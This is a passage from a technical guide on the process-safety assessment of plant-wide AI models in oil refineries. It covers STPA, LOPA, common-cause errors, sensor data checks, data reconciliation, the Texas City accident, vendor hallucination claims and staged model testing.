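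The model might also give the advice when cutting heat is wrong, for example because a faulty pressure sensor reads high. If the operator follows it, butane stays in the gasoline. This mostly costs money until the gasoline reaches a storage tank at atmospheric pressure, where the butane can boil off and form a flammable cloud. In the handbook's format, the analyst writes: "The plant-wide model recommends cutting reboiler heat while the condenser has its full cooling, so gasoline with too much butane can reach the tank." This sentence gives the source, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context has to be the true state of the plant. "While the sensor reads high" would be a cause, and a constraint written around one cause would not cover the others.

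Late advice can be worse than none if it leads the operator to repeat a correction. For example, an operator who has already cut the heat by 10% may cut it by another 10% when a recommendation calculated from five-minute-old data arrives. Advice can also come too early. If the model forecasts a surge of light feed and the operator cuts the heat before the surge arrives, the column separates poorly in the meantime. Each recommendation therefore needs to show the time of its data and the setpoint it assumes, and the screen should withdraw it if that setpoint has changed.

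The operator might also follow good advice for too long. Suppose the cooling recovers at four o'clock, but the recommendation had no end condition. The next shift inherits a low heat setpoint without knowing why, and butane runs into the gasoline all night. But restoring the heat too soon would bring the pressure problem back. Each recommendation should therefore include the measurement that ends it and a time limit.

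Finally, advice to cut reboiler heat can be right for the debutaniser but harmful elsewhere. In some refineries, hot oil from the cracker heats the reboiler and then returns to the cracker's main distillation column. If the reboiler takes less heat, the oil returns hotter and the main column sends more vapour to a gas compressor. If the compressor is already at capacity, the surplus goes to the flare. If it has spare capacity, more light material reaches the debutaniser, which the advice was supposed to relieve. The constraint is that the model may recommend the cut only if the compressor has measured spare capacity.

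The handbook recognises four types of unsafe command: one that is missing, one that does harm when given, one with the wrong timing and one with the wrong duration. It treats this list as complete, so the compressor case is a special form of the second type. It deserves its own line because an analyst who looked only at the debutaniser would never write down the compressor as context. Nothing in this case has to break, since, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes, the state of the system can make a command unsafe even when every component in the control loop works properly. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), a study of language-model agents on a simulated plant, points out that an agent may also identify a fault correctly and still recommend something that hastens a trip.

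Causes are harder to find in a learned model because engineers can't read its logic. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that analysts have to reinterpret the steps of STPA for trained control policies. The cause will often be a gap in the training data, which might include no days when the condenser was fouled and the compressor was at full capacity. Engineers can find out how the model behaves in those conditions only by testing it.

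STPA doesn't replace the HAZOP. According to the handbook, STPA's control diagrams usually leave out physical relationships, such as how close two vessels stand or how a fire would spread. STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts must keep an unsafe recommendation in the analysis even if a trip exists. A site that applies STPA to every output of a plant-wide model will get a very long list of unsafe recommendations, so it would be reasonable to start with outputs that affect shared equipment.

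### What sharing one model adds

Separate models of ten units would make errors too. One shared model changes how those errors combine.

Suppose ten units draw steam from the same boilers, and the forecast of each unit's demand is typically wrong by 1 tonne an hour (one standard deviation). If the ten errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by √10, or about 3.2 tonnes an hour. If they all come from one bad input to a shared model, all ten forecasts are too high or too low together, and the total is typically wrong by 10 tonnes an hour. With 10 tonnes an hour of boiler capacity to spare above the forecast total and normally distributed errors, demand would exceed capacity about 0.08% of the time in the first case and 16% in the second. Testing one unit at a time would not reveal this difference, because each unit's forecast is equally accurate in both cases.

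In engineering, a common-cause failure is one fault that disables or misleads several functions. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) analyses the same problem in farming. When many farms take fertiliser advice from one model, its errors can lead them all to apply too much or too little. In the study's economic model, the cost grows with the square of the total imbalance. By that rule, the shared error in the steam example would cost ten times as much as the independent ones.

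A site also loses independent opinions, because the debutaniser's operator, the process engineer and the planner may all read the same forecast. If the engineer approves the operator's proposal based on the same forecast, that approval is not an independent check.

Buying a second model may not restore an independent check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found across three datasets that more accurate language models tend to make similar mistakes. That result may not hold for refinery models, but training two models on data from the same historian is an obvious source of shared errors. A better check would use data the model doesn't receive, such as a field operator's pressure gauge reading or a material balance that an engineer calculates from different meters.

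Changes that benefit individual units can also exhaust the capacity of systems they share. Suppose the cooling-water system has 15% to spare and the model finds a profitable change in each of five units, each using 4% of the system's capacity. Any three of the changes would fit, but all five need 20%. A plant-wide model should detect this because it covers all five units, but only if it includes cooling water as a measured limit. This needs checking, since utilities often have fewer meters than process units. The flare needs checking too, because engineers size it for a list of emergencies, such as a site-wide power cut, that may not include a simultaneous upset in several units caused by one model's advice.

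The same error could also appear at several sites. Emerson advertises its hybrid models as applicable to a wide range of refinery operations worldwide. Chemical Processing's *How AI and Machine Learning Are Transforming Plant Maintenance and Operations* includes contrary advice from Siemens that a single model cannot be applied beyond the scope it was created for. If a vendor sends one faulty update to twenty refineries, they could all receive bad advice before staff at the first affected site understand what went wrong. Backup plans would also be less reliable if a company intends to cover a lost unit at one refinery with extra production at another that runs the same software.

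Researchers disagree about how serious the risks of sharing a model are in general. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises the standard worry, from Kleinberg and Raghavan, that institutions using one model make perfectly correlated errors and lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against a quick analogy with crops and casts doubt on some of the objections to shared models, but it deals with decisions such as hiring and lending. Sharing a model across refineries has an advantage, because a vendor that finds a fault at one site can correct it at all of them. This depends on sites reporting faults quickly and on the vendor releasing updates to a few sites first.

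### Layer of protection analysis

STPA and HAZOP identify what could go wrong, but a site also has to judge how often it might happen. Many sites use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for this. An analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often its initiating event occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each protection layer fails when needed.

Excessive pressure can build in the debutaniser when more light gas arrives than the condenser can handle. If this happens once in ten years, the operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten, and the high-pressure trip fails one time in 100, the calculated accident rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.0001 a year. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) lists one in ten as a typical failure rate for operator responses to alarms.

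Now suppose the model causes the event. It overestimates the condenser's capacity, so it recommends running the cracker five degrees hotter. Because of the same error, it forecasts that the pressure will soon level off and doesn't advise cutting the reboiler heat, so the operator waits. The operator's response now gives no protection, and the result is 0.1 × 1 × 0.01, or 0.001. If the model also triples the number of initiating events, the result is 0.003, 30 times the original figure.

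| Case | Initiating events a year | Operator fails | Trip fails | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model plays no part | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The model misleads the operator in one event in ten | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00019 |
| The model causes every event and misleads the operator | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| The model also triples the events | 0.3 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

In the second row, the model misleads the operator in only one event in ten, and the operator fails in one in ten of the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19, almost double the 0.1 it would be if the model never misled the operator.

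The last row is pessimistic, because the operator might still handle pump failures and other ordinary causes as well as before. An earlier paper by Chambers compares LOPA for one initiating event with LOPA for several, and LOPA for several fits this problem better. If the 0.1 ordinary events a year keep their full protection and the model adds 0.2 events a year in which it misleads the operator, the total is 0.0001 + 0.002, or 0.0021 a year.

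All four rows assume that the trip still works. The model could make that assumption false without giving any advice on bypassing a trip. If it diagnoses the trip's pressure transmitter as faulty and a technician bypasses the trip to replace the transmitter, neither layer is working, and the accident rate is 0.1 a year for as long as the bypass lasts. Bridges and Dowell, who helped to invent the method, insist with Massello in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (2026) that the analyst count bypasses as part of the layer. The calculation also leaves out the relief valve, and including it would reduce every figure. Bridges and colleagues say that, where isolation valves could block a relief valve, analysts should assume that it fails one time in ten until the site proves that people rarely leave those valves closed.

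The rule that a shared model is most likely to break is independence, which applies to people as well as instruments. Bridges and colleagues allow an analyst to count each work group only once in a scenario, so a second operator on the same shift does not count as another safeguard. With a plant-wide model, this principle should extend across work groups, because people in different groups are not independent if they rely on the same forecast. Even without AI, an operator's independence is hard to demonstrate because, as slides from HSE (2016) warn, the operator both runs the process and responds to its failures.

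Bridges and colleagues say that analysts can't use LOPA when layers depend on each other. Analysts then need an event tree or a fault tree, which are diagrams of how failures combine. Giving the operator no credit is a simple way to stay within LOPA. A site that wants partial credit, as in the table's second row, should draw the fault tree and produce evidence of how often the model misleads people.

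The 2025 worksheets by Chambers show how easily an analysis can fail to account for the problem. In one scenario, drift causes the factory vehicle to hit something. Chambers starts at 0.1 events a year and credits four layers: anomaly detection in the vehicle's software, an operator's remote override, a second collision-avoidance system with different sensors, and an emergency stop button that a person presses. The result is 0.000001 events a year, against a target of 0.00001. He notes that the anomaly detection could fail along with the main AI if both learned from similar data, but he still gives it full credit. Without that credit, the result only just meets the target. If the same crew provides both the override and the button, the one-group rule removes another factor of ten in credit, leaving the result at ten times the target.

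None of these figures is precise. Bridges and colleagues say a typical input could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and they consider results below 0.0001 a year unsupportable. They give the example of nuclear power, where designers calculated about one meltdown per million reactor-years. The paper counts five publicly reported meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, plus three that it says countries kept quiet, which is hundreds of times the predicted rate. The original debutaniser figure of 0.0001 is therefore at the limit of what they consider supportable. The comparison between the rows is more reliable than any single row, and it indicates that a shared model can remove one or two of the factors of ten in risk reduction that the site relies on.

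### Operating closer to the limits

An optimiser can increase the number of initiating events even if it makes no errors. Many plants earn more when they run near their limits, so a model that improves profit will tend to move operation towards them.

Suppose the debutaniser has an upper pressure limit of 11.0 bar and averages 10.2 bar, with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar. The margin is 0.8 bar, or four standard deviations. Higher pressure makes the vapour easier to condense, so the model recommends 10.4 bar to make room for more feed. This reduces the margin to three standard deviations. If the pressure is normally distributed, the chance that it exceeds the limit at a given moment rises from about 0.003% to 0.13%, which increases the expected time above the limit from about 17 minutes a year to nearly 12 hours.

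Control engineers reasonably argue that better control reduces variation, so the plant can run closer to the limit at no extra risk. If the new system also cuts the standard deviation to 0.15 bar, the remaining 0.6 bar margin is again four standard deviations. This long-standing justification for advanced process control is sound as long as the site measures the reduction before moving closer to the limit and the reduction holds under abnormal conditions. A 0.6 bar margin still leaves less room than a 0.8 bar margin for the disturbance from a pump failure, however steady the column was beforehand.

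Real process data may not follow a normal distribution. A column that runs in two operating regimes has two typical pressures, and a single bell curve fitted to both describes neither regime accurately. Feed changes and equipment failures produce more extreme values than the curve predicts. A controller holds the pressure well until its vent valve is fully open and then can't hold it at all, so pressure behaves differently near the limit than in most of the data. Successive readings also depend on each other. Seventeen minutes above the limit could be seventeen brief excursions or one long one, which is more dangerous.

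The result depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. Under a heavier-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom scaled to the same standard deviation, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 0.31% at four standard deviations and 0.69% at three. Cutting the margin only about doubles the risk, but the risk at four standard deviations was already about 100 times what the normal curve gave. A site should therefore count how often the pressure comes within set distances of the limit in each operating regime, and check whether those counts rise once people follow the model, rather than quote the factor of 43 as a forecast.

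The high-pressure alarm will also sound more often when the column runs closer to the alarm setting. If the site raises the setting to reduce the number of alarms, the operator has less time between the alarm and the trip. Raising the setting needs its own review, even if everyone involved considers it a minor cleanup.

### Whether a plant-wide view removes more hazards than it adds

Unit-level tools also have a serious fault. A model of the debutaniser alone would recommend cutting the reboiler heat even when the gas compressor was at full capacity. Operators make the same mistake today when they are busy and nobody phones the next control desk. A plant-wide model with good data from the compressor could withhold that recommendation. It could also reveal interactions that the HAZOP team missed.

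Fewer upsets would also mean fewer shutdowns. A trip protects the plant, but *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) notes that process-safety incidents concentrate in start-ups and shutdowns. Preventing a needless trip therefore removes some risk as well as saving money.

The argument is plausible, and it is the best safety reason to buy such a model. But it depends on accurate predictions across units, which the vendors have yet to demonstrate publicly. It also assumes that the site keeps the safety benefit. If the site responds to every avoided upset by running closer to its limits, it may increase profit without reducing risk.

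Counting accidents at one site won't settle the question. If the true rate of initiating events rose from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, there would still be a 22% chance of seeing none in five years. The site needs to count more frequent events, such as trips, alarms that demand a response, flare valve openings and minutes spent beyond a safe limit. The counts should cover the whole site, including the steam and cooling-water systems, because an improvement at the debutaniser could cause problems at the boilers. Near-miss reports are less useful, because a rise might only mean that people have started reporting properly. Bridges and colleagues estimate that the industry reports about two near misses for each loss event, when there should be 20 to 100.

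To measure the model's effect, a plant can choose at random each week whether operators see its recommendations, then compare the two sets of weeks at similar throughput. This is better than comparing the year before the model was introduced with the year after, which would mix up the model's effect with changes in feed, weather and maintenance. The method works for advice whose effects fade within a day or two, but not for slow damage such as coking.

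It would also help to have a list of interactions that the hazard review missed but the model revealed and engineers confirmed, and a list of upsets that followed the model's advice. A net gain in safety would mean fewer demands on the trips and relief valves across the site, no smaller margins, and a first list that clearly outweighs the second. A vendor with only the first list has shown that the model is useful, but not that it improves safety.

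### A worked hazard record

The record below covers the debutaniser case from the layer of protection analysis, using illustrative numbers. It lists shared dependencies separately from safeguards because they are what a plant-wide model changes most, and an ordinary HAZOP worksheet has no column for them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Advice to raise the cracker's reactor temperature by 5 °C. A person makes the change. |
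| Cause | The condenser has fouled since the last retraining, and the model overestimates its capacity. |
| Consequence | The cracker sends more light gas than the condenser can handle. Pressure rises in the debutaniser. If the protection fails, the column releases butane, which can ignite. |
| Why the operator may not respond | The same overestimate produces a forecast that the pressure will level off, so no advice to cut the reboiler heat appears. |
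| Safeguards with credit | High-pressure trip with its own transmitter and valve, which fails one time in 100. The relief valve also earns credit, after a check of its isolation valves. |
| Safeguards without credit | The operator's response, the process engineer's approval and the model's own early warning. |
| Shared dependencies | The estimate of condenser capacity, the cracker's feed meter, the historian, and one forecast on the screens of the operator, engineer and planner. |
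| Estimated frequency | 0.003 accidents a year before credit for the relief valve, against 0.0001 without the model. |
| Constraint | No advice to run the cracker hotter while the debutaniser's vent valve is more than half open. The control system checks the valve position without using the model. |
| Required test | Reduce the condenser's capacity by 20% in a simulator without changing the model, in hot and cool weather and at high and low feed. In every run, the constraint must block the advice before the high-pressure alarm, and the alarm and trip must work while the forecast is wrong. Then repeat the runs with operators and record how many act within ten minutes. |

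Screening software can later apply the constraint as a rule, but its results will depend on how well people write the rules. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for checking advice from language models in industry, cautions that incomplete procedures or incorrect safety constraints can produce misleading verdicts, and that its checks do not replace HAZOP or LOPA. The operator trial in the last row could change the estimate. If nearly all the operators ignore the forecast and respond to the alarm in time, the site has grounds to draw a fault tree and reclaim part of the operator's credit. If they wait for the pressure to level off, the site has to add another safeguard or stop the model from giving this advice.

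## Checking the sensor data, physics and documents behind the advice

In the debutaniser's hazard record, the model overestimates the condenser's capacity because the condenser has fouled. A faulty flow meter or an out-of-date drawing could cause the same overestimate, and the operator's screen would look the same. Engineers therefore have to check the model's inputs as well as its outputs.

### Seven checks on the plant's data

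The first check compares readings with each sensor's range. A pressure transmitter set for 0 to 16 bar can't report 17 bar, so an hour at exactly 16.0 means only that the pressure was at least 16. A broken wire usually gives a reading at or below the bottom of the range, which the historian may store as an ordinary zero. The check should also look for readings that never change or that change faster than the equipment could.

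A reading within range can still be wrong, so technicians calibrate the sensor against a reference instrument. They also need to check the assumptions in the sensor's settings. One common flow meter measures the pressure drop across a plate with a hole in it and converts it to a mass flow using a fixed density. If the feed becomes 10% less dense, the true flow is √0.9, or about 95%, of the displayed flow, and testing only the pressure measurement won't reveal the error.

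Readings from different units must also line up in time. Suppose a change at the cracker takes 20 minutes to reach the debutaniser, but the debutaniser's clock is half an hour slow. The historian will then show the debutaniser reacting before the cracker changed. Data compression causes a subtler error, because the historian drops small changes and software often fills the gaps with a straight line between the stored values. The estimate for 10:05 then depends partly on the reading from 10:10, which a live model wouldn't have yet. Applied Computing says Orbital learns from "raw, unsampled data", but that helps only if the site kept the raw readings.

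Missing values are rarely random. An analyser may cut out during the very pressure surge that engineers most want the model to learn from. Deleting the incomplete records removes the surge from the data, and filling the gap with the last good value makes the readings look steady. Marking every gap and counting the gaps separately for normal running and for upsets is safer.

Laboratory results arrive late. If an operator draws a gasoline sample at 6:00 and the laboratory enters the result at 10:00, the result describes the column at 6:00, but the model can't use it until 10:00. If the training data makes the result available at 6:00, the model gets it four hours too early and will do better in tests than in the plant.

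Each measurement in the historian has a name, or tag, that can stay the same when the instrument changes. If technicians replace a transmitter that measures pressure relative to the atmosphere with one that measures absolute pressure, the values under that tag jump by about 1 bar. On a column that averages 10.2 bar, with a limit of 11.0, the jump looks like a dangerous excursion. Engineers need a dated list of these changes so they can convert the older values before training.

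Maintenance periods are easy to miss because the historian may not record them. When a technician tests a transmitter with artificial pressures, the historian stores the test values alongside real readings. Maintenance also changes the plant, so data from before a condenser was cleaned describes a condenser with less capacity. The example scope for the debutaniser gave the model no maintenance records, so an engineer would have to mark these periods by hand.

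All seven checks look for accidental faults, and someone who tampered with the data deliberately could make it pass them.

### Data recorded under automatic control

Accurate data can still mislead a model about cause and effect. Take a cooler whose controller opens the cooling-water valve when the temperature rises. Each 1% of opening lowers the temperature by 0.5 °C, and the controller opens the valve by 2% for each degree above the setpoint. Suppose a warm batch of feed would raise the temperature by 4 °C if the valve stayed still. The temperature settles 2 °C above the setpoint with the valve 4% further open, because 4 − (0.5 × 4) = 2. If the batch would raise the temperature by 8 °C instead, it settles 4 °C above the setpoint with the valve 8% further open. A model trained on these readings could wrongly learn that opening the valve raises the temperature.

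Each extra 1% of valve opening in the historian therefore goes with a temperature 0.5 °C higher. A model fitted to this pattern will predict that opening the valve warms the stream, when each extra 1% actually cools it by 0.5 °C. If an engineer asks how to cool the stream by 2 °C, the model will recommend closing the valve by 4%, which would warm the stream by 2 °C.

The same model can forecast the temperature well, because the valve and the temperature rise together while the controller is working. Good forecasts are therefore not evidence that a model's advice is right.

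A better controller hides even more of the valve's effect. Most PID controllers keep moving the valve until the temperature returns to its setpoint. The temperature then hardly varies, so in the data the valve appears to have no effect.

Adding the feed temperature to the data doesn't solve the problem in this example, because the same feed temperature always produces the same valve position. The data must also include times when the valve moved for some other reason. Engineers can collect such data by running tests in which they move the valve by a few per cent at times chosen in advance. Such tests disturb production and need a safety review, so a site may run them only on the valves that matter most to the advice.

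The data should also show when a controller was in manual and what the operators did. The Next Web reports that Orbital accounts for what operators are doing, but no model can account for actions nobody recorded, such as a field operator opening a bypass by hand. A simpler check, like the one Cohen describes at Imubit, is to test the model on valves whose effects engineers already know. If the model gets the direction of one valve's effect wrong, engineers have little reason to trust its advice on less familiar valves.

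### Two ways to build in physics

Physical laws can rule out some wrong answers. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *How AI Narrows the Planning-Operations Gap at Oil Refineries*, Emerson's regional vice president, Hussein Zein, argues for the company's hybrid models. The article notes that a model based only on data may recommend something physically impossible or fail in conditions it was never trained on.

The simplest law to build in is the mass balance. When a column runs steadily, its feed F equals the sum of its products, P₁ and P₂. Engineers can add a penalty for breaking this rule to the quantity that training minimises:

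Loss = average of (forecast − measurement)² + λ × average of (F − P₁ − P₂)²

Here F, P₁ and P₂ are the model's forecasts, and engineers choose λ to set how heavily violations are penalized. The penalty tends to make violations smaller across the training data, but it does not limit the size of the violation in any single forecast, and violations can grow in an unfamiliar operating regime.

The alternative is a hard constraint on the outputs. The model predicts the feed and a fraction s between 0 and 1, and the software calculates the products from them:

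P₁ = sF and P₂ = (1 − s)F

The products now add up to the feed in every forecast. For a larger set of balances, the software can correct the model's raw outputs y with the formula y′ = y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹Ay, where each row of the matrix A contains one balance. For this column, A is the single row (1, −1, −1). The correction makes Ay′ = 0, so every balance holds to within rounding error.

Neither version guarantees correct forecasts. If the true split is 0.6 and the model predicts 0.9, the flows still balance. A hard constraint can also do harm when the balance is wrong. If liquid is building up in the column, or a vent line is missing from the equations, the constraint assigns the missing material to a product that never received it. A penalty leaves some of the discrepancy visible. Hard constraints therefore seem sensible only for balances in which the site measures every stream and any build-up.

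Applied Computing says every Orbital prediction respects mass balance, energy conservation and reaction kinetics. Its *Benchmarking Orbital as the new State-of-the-Art* lists "residual error on governing equations" among its metrics. A hard constraint would leave no residual worth measuring, so Orbital may enforce some equations only through a penalty. A buyer should ask which equations are hard constraints, which are enforced through penalties, and what happens when a unit isn't running steadily.

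### Data reconciliation

Engineers also use balances to correct measurements, a practice called data reconciliation. Suppose a column's feed meter reads 100 tonnes an hour and its two product meters read 60 and 36, so 4 tonnes an hour are missing. If the three meters have equal variance, meaning their random errors are typically the same size, the software finds the flows that minimise

(F − 100)² + (P₁ − 60)² + (P₂ − 36)², subject to F = P₁ + P₂.

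The solution splits the gap equally, adjusting each meter by 4/3 tonnes an hour. The feed falls to 98.67 and the products rise to 61.33 and 37.33. If engineers replaced the constraint with a penalty of weight λ, the remaining gap would be 4/(1 + 3λ), which is 1 tonne an hour when λ is 1 and 0.13 when λ is 10.

If the only error is that the second product meter reads 4 too low, the true flows are 100, 60 and 40. The adjusted values balance, but the feed is 1.33 too low, the first product 1.33 too high and the second product 2.67 too low. Two of the three readings were correct before the adjustment. The total squared error still drops from 16 to about 10.7. Reconciliation brings the set of readings closer to the truth whenever the balance is true, but physical consistency doesn't prove that any one value is right.

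The balance alone can't identify the bad meter either. A feed meter reading 4 too high, or a first product meter reading 4 too low, could also produce readings of 100, 60 and 36. An engineer needs another measurement to tell them apart, such as how fast the second product's tank is filling. Two faults can also cancel out. If the feed meter and the second product meter both read 4 too low, the readings are 96, 60 and 36, which balance, so the software corrects nothing.

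A site should keep the raw readings beside the adjusted ones and track the adjustments over time. Random errors push the adjustments in both directions, so a month of adjustments in the same direction suggests a lasting fault in a meter or a mistake in the balance. Tracking matters more for a model that engineers recalibrate regularly. Zein says recalibration lets hybrid models follow equipment wear and declining catalysts. But if a product meter drifts low, the data looks much like data from a catalyst losing yield, and recalibration would build the meter's error into the model.

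### The false level reading at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without removing any. The tower overflowed, its relief valves opened, and liquid erupted from a vent stack that had no flare. The resulting vapour cloud ignited.

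The tower's level transmitter gave a plausible reading all morning.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level, calculated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 am | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 am | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 pm | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 pm | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The transmitter measured only a 5-foot span near the bottom of the tower. It worked by weighing a float-like cylinder, which seems lighter as liquid rises around it. Once the cylinder is submerged, its apparent weight depends only on the liquid's density. As the furnace heated the tower, the liquid became less dense and the reading fell. The operator believed the reading because he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up.

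Of the seven data checks, only calibration would have directly exposed this fault. The readings were within range, kept changing and had no obvious gaps. But the data sheet for calibrating the transmitter dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process with a different liquid. Historical data wouldn't have helped much, because operators had filled the tower above the transmitter's range in 15 of the 19 start-ups since April 2000. A model trained on those records might well have treated a nearly full reading as normal.

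A model would have needed measurements that didn't depend on this transmitter, and some were already available. At 10:10 am the control system showed about 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outlet valve was shut, so even the 4,100 was false, but the two readings still showed a surplus of 15,900 barrels a day. Later that morning the true level was rising by about 50 feet an hour, so a surplus of that size would have filled the transmitter's whole span in under ten minutes. A falling level was not believable given those flows. The control system displayed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate the balance between them.

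The type of balance also matters. A balance that included build-up in the tower could have exposed the contradiction. A steady-state constraint would have forced inflow and outflow to match and hidden the best evidence that the tower was filling.

Pressure at the base of the tower would have been a stronger check. Liquid 60% as dense as water adds about 41 pounds per square inch at a depth of 158 feet and about 2 at 8 feet. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists a bottom pressure transmitter, a differential pressure transmitter and a second level instrument higher up as possible additions. The tower had none of these in service to warn the operator.

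It did have a backup alarm and a sight glass, a window for viewing the level directly, but the glass had been too dirty to read for years. The alarm should have sounded at about 78%, but it stayed silent during the night when the transmitter read 99%. That mismatch indicated a fault hours before the explosion. But operators didn't know the alarm's setting, and the control data and procedures didn't include it, so a model relying on those sources couldn't have made the comparison.

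Extra instruments also have to work. In December 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled another tower during start-up after a new level transmitter failed. The pressure indicators that could have revealed the problem were out of order.

Nobody can say whether a model with better measurements would have prevented the Texas City accident. Its warning would have gone to an operator who was running three units, had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and had no experienced supervisor on the start-up. A device that automatically shut off the feed at a high liquid level would have been a more direct safeguard and would not have needed AI.

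The investigation also blamed cost-cutting and poor maintenance, which can degrade a model's data. US process safety rules do not require a management-of-change review for budget or staffing cuts. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended requiring one after the accident, and its *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* lists that recommendation as still open in March 2025. A site could therefore cut its instrument technicians without reviewing the effect on the readings the model depends on.

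### Errors in drawings, procedures and equations

A piping and instrumentation diagram shows a unit's equipment, pipes, valves and instruments. If engineers add a bypass around the debutaniser and nobody updates the diagram, a language model that reads it will leave the bypass out of the balance. A hard constraint will then assign the bypass flow to another pipe. Someone has to walk through the unit and check it against the diagram.

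Incorrect labels cause similar trouble. At Texas City, the overflow went to a drum whose high-level alarm was listed in the critical alarm database as "Cooling Tower Sump Low Level". A language model using that database would have had the wrong equipment and a low level instead of a high one.

Superseded procedures are harder to spot because they may look official. The tower's relief valves had been set at 70 pounds per square inch or slightly more. The refinery lowered the settings to between 40 and 42, but the procedures didn't reflect the change, and managers still certified them every year as up to date. A model that took the old setting from a document would treat 60 pounds per square inch as safe when the valves would already be open. An engineer should therefore confirm each limit against the current equipment rather than rely on an approval date alone.

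A document's conclusions can also be wrong. One safety review at the refinery concluded that overfilling the tower was not a credible scenario, partly because the tower had the level transmitter and its alarm. A language model could quote that conclusion accurately, with a reference, and still mislead readers.

The equations that Orbital's language model extracts from documents can be wrong too. In the flow meter described earlier, flow varies with the square root of the pressure drop. If the pressure drop falls to a quarter, the flow halves, from 100 to 50. If the language model misses the square root sign, the extracted equation will give 25. Checking units can catch some errors, but a wrong constant with the right units will pass. The site should record each extracted equation's source and revision number, have an engineer approve the equation, and test it on a case with a known answer.

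### Testing the "Zero Hallucinations" claim

Whether Applied Computing's claim is plausible depends on what counts as a hallucination. The company's benchmark page defines the hallucination rate as the percentage of "fabricated/inaccurate responses", which would include repeating the false reading that the Texas City tower was at 78% and falling. "Zero" is a far stronger claim under this definition than under one that covers only invented statements, which would not count that error.

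The company relies on two safeguards, physical constraints and declining to answer when Orbital lacks confidence. Neither covers all the errors described above.

| Source of error | What physical constraints can do | What declining to answer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A false reading within range | Reveal an imbalance, if other meters cover the same material | Little, because the reading looks normal |
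| Two meter faults that cancel | Nothing, if the balance has no other measurement | Little, because the readings agree |
| Cause and effect reversed by a controller | Catch it, if an equation covers the valve's effect | Little, because the model fits the data well |
| An outdated diagram or procedure | Reveal some missing pipes, but not an old pressure limit | Help, if another document contradicts it |
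| A wrongly extracted equation | Nothing, if the wrong equation is the constraint | Help, if the software compares the equation with plant data |

Applied Computing's own wording also varies. *Unlocking the 92% of Untapped Data* (2025) promises "near-zero hallucinations", while *Trust and Safety* gives "less than a 1% error rate, minimising hallucinations", without defining an error or describing a test. If the figure means fewer than one answer in 100 is wrong, a control room that asks 200 questions a day could still get one or two wrong answers daily.

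Applied Computing's only published benchmark figures are for forecasts of three standard equations from physics and mathematics. Orbital's mean squared errors are 0.04 to 0.07, against 0.12 to 0.28 for three other types of model. This is some evidence that Orbital can forecast well-understood problems, but the tests involve no refinery, faulty sensor or outdated procedure. The company names the hallucination rate as a metric but gives no figure, and it marks its planned comparisons with two general language models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, "Coming Soon". Outsiders would struggle to check further because, according to The Next Web, operating data from working refineries isn't public.

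No public evidence therefore supports a claim of "zero" hallucinations, and no finite test could prove it. A buyer can measure how often the product is wrong by testing it with questions that include false readings, superseded procedures and questions the documents don't answer. The arithmetic is the same as for demands on a safety function, so about 300 such questions, drawn at random from a realistic set and answered without an error, would support a claim that the error rate is below 1%. The buyer should also count refusals, because a model that declined every question would score zero hallucinations.

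## Testing the model before operators rely on it

A model with sound data and correct equations can still give bad advice, so the site has to test the whole product before anyone uses it. Each of the five stages below is more expensive than the last and can expose errors that earlier stages can't. Engineers should freeze one version of the model before testing starts.

| Stage | Question it answers | Result that should stop progress |
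|---|---|---|
| Later time periods | Does the model forecast well on data recorded after its training data ends? | It does no better than a forecast that nothing will change |
| Unseen operating regimes | How does it behave in a way of running the plant that training left out? | Its errors grow but its stated uncertainty doesn't |
| Injected faults | Does it detect bad readings and failing equipment in time? | It misses a fault that an existing alarm catches, or gives hazardous advice because of one |
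| Dynamic simulation | What happens to the plant when someone follows the advice? | A trip occurs that would not have occurred without the model |
| Shadow operation | Does it work on live data, with today's equipment and real delays? | It makes a hazardous recommendation that no safeguard would have blocked |

After a stop, the team has to find the cause and correct it. If the correction involves retraining the model, the new version has to start again from the first stage.

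### Later months and unfamiliar regimes

Suppose a refinery has five years of historian data. Its engineers can train the model on the first three years, adjust it on the fourth and keep the fifth for a single final test. They need a full year for the test because the debutaniser's condenser has less capacity in August than in February. If they use the fifth year to choose among ten versions, the chosen version's score will be partly luck.

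Picking test readings at random from all five years makes the test too easy. The pressure at 10:02 is nearly the same as at 10:01, so a model trained on the 10:01 reading needs little skill to predict the 10:02 one. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured a related effect on simulated jet engines. They set a model's error ranges using either random readings from all the training engines or whole engines kept apart for the purpose. The ranges based on random readings were 10–30% narrower and contained the true value 2 to 6 percentage points less often on new engines. The refinery equivalent of a whole engine might be a furnace's run between two cleanings, and each run should be entirely in the training data or the test data.

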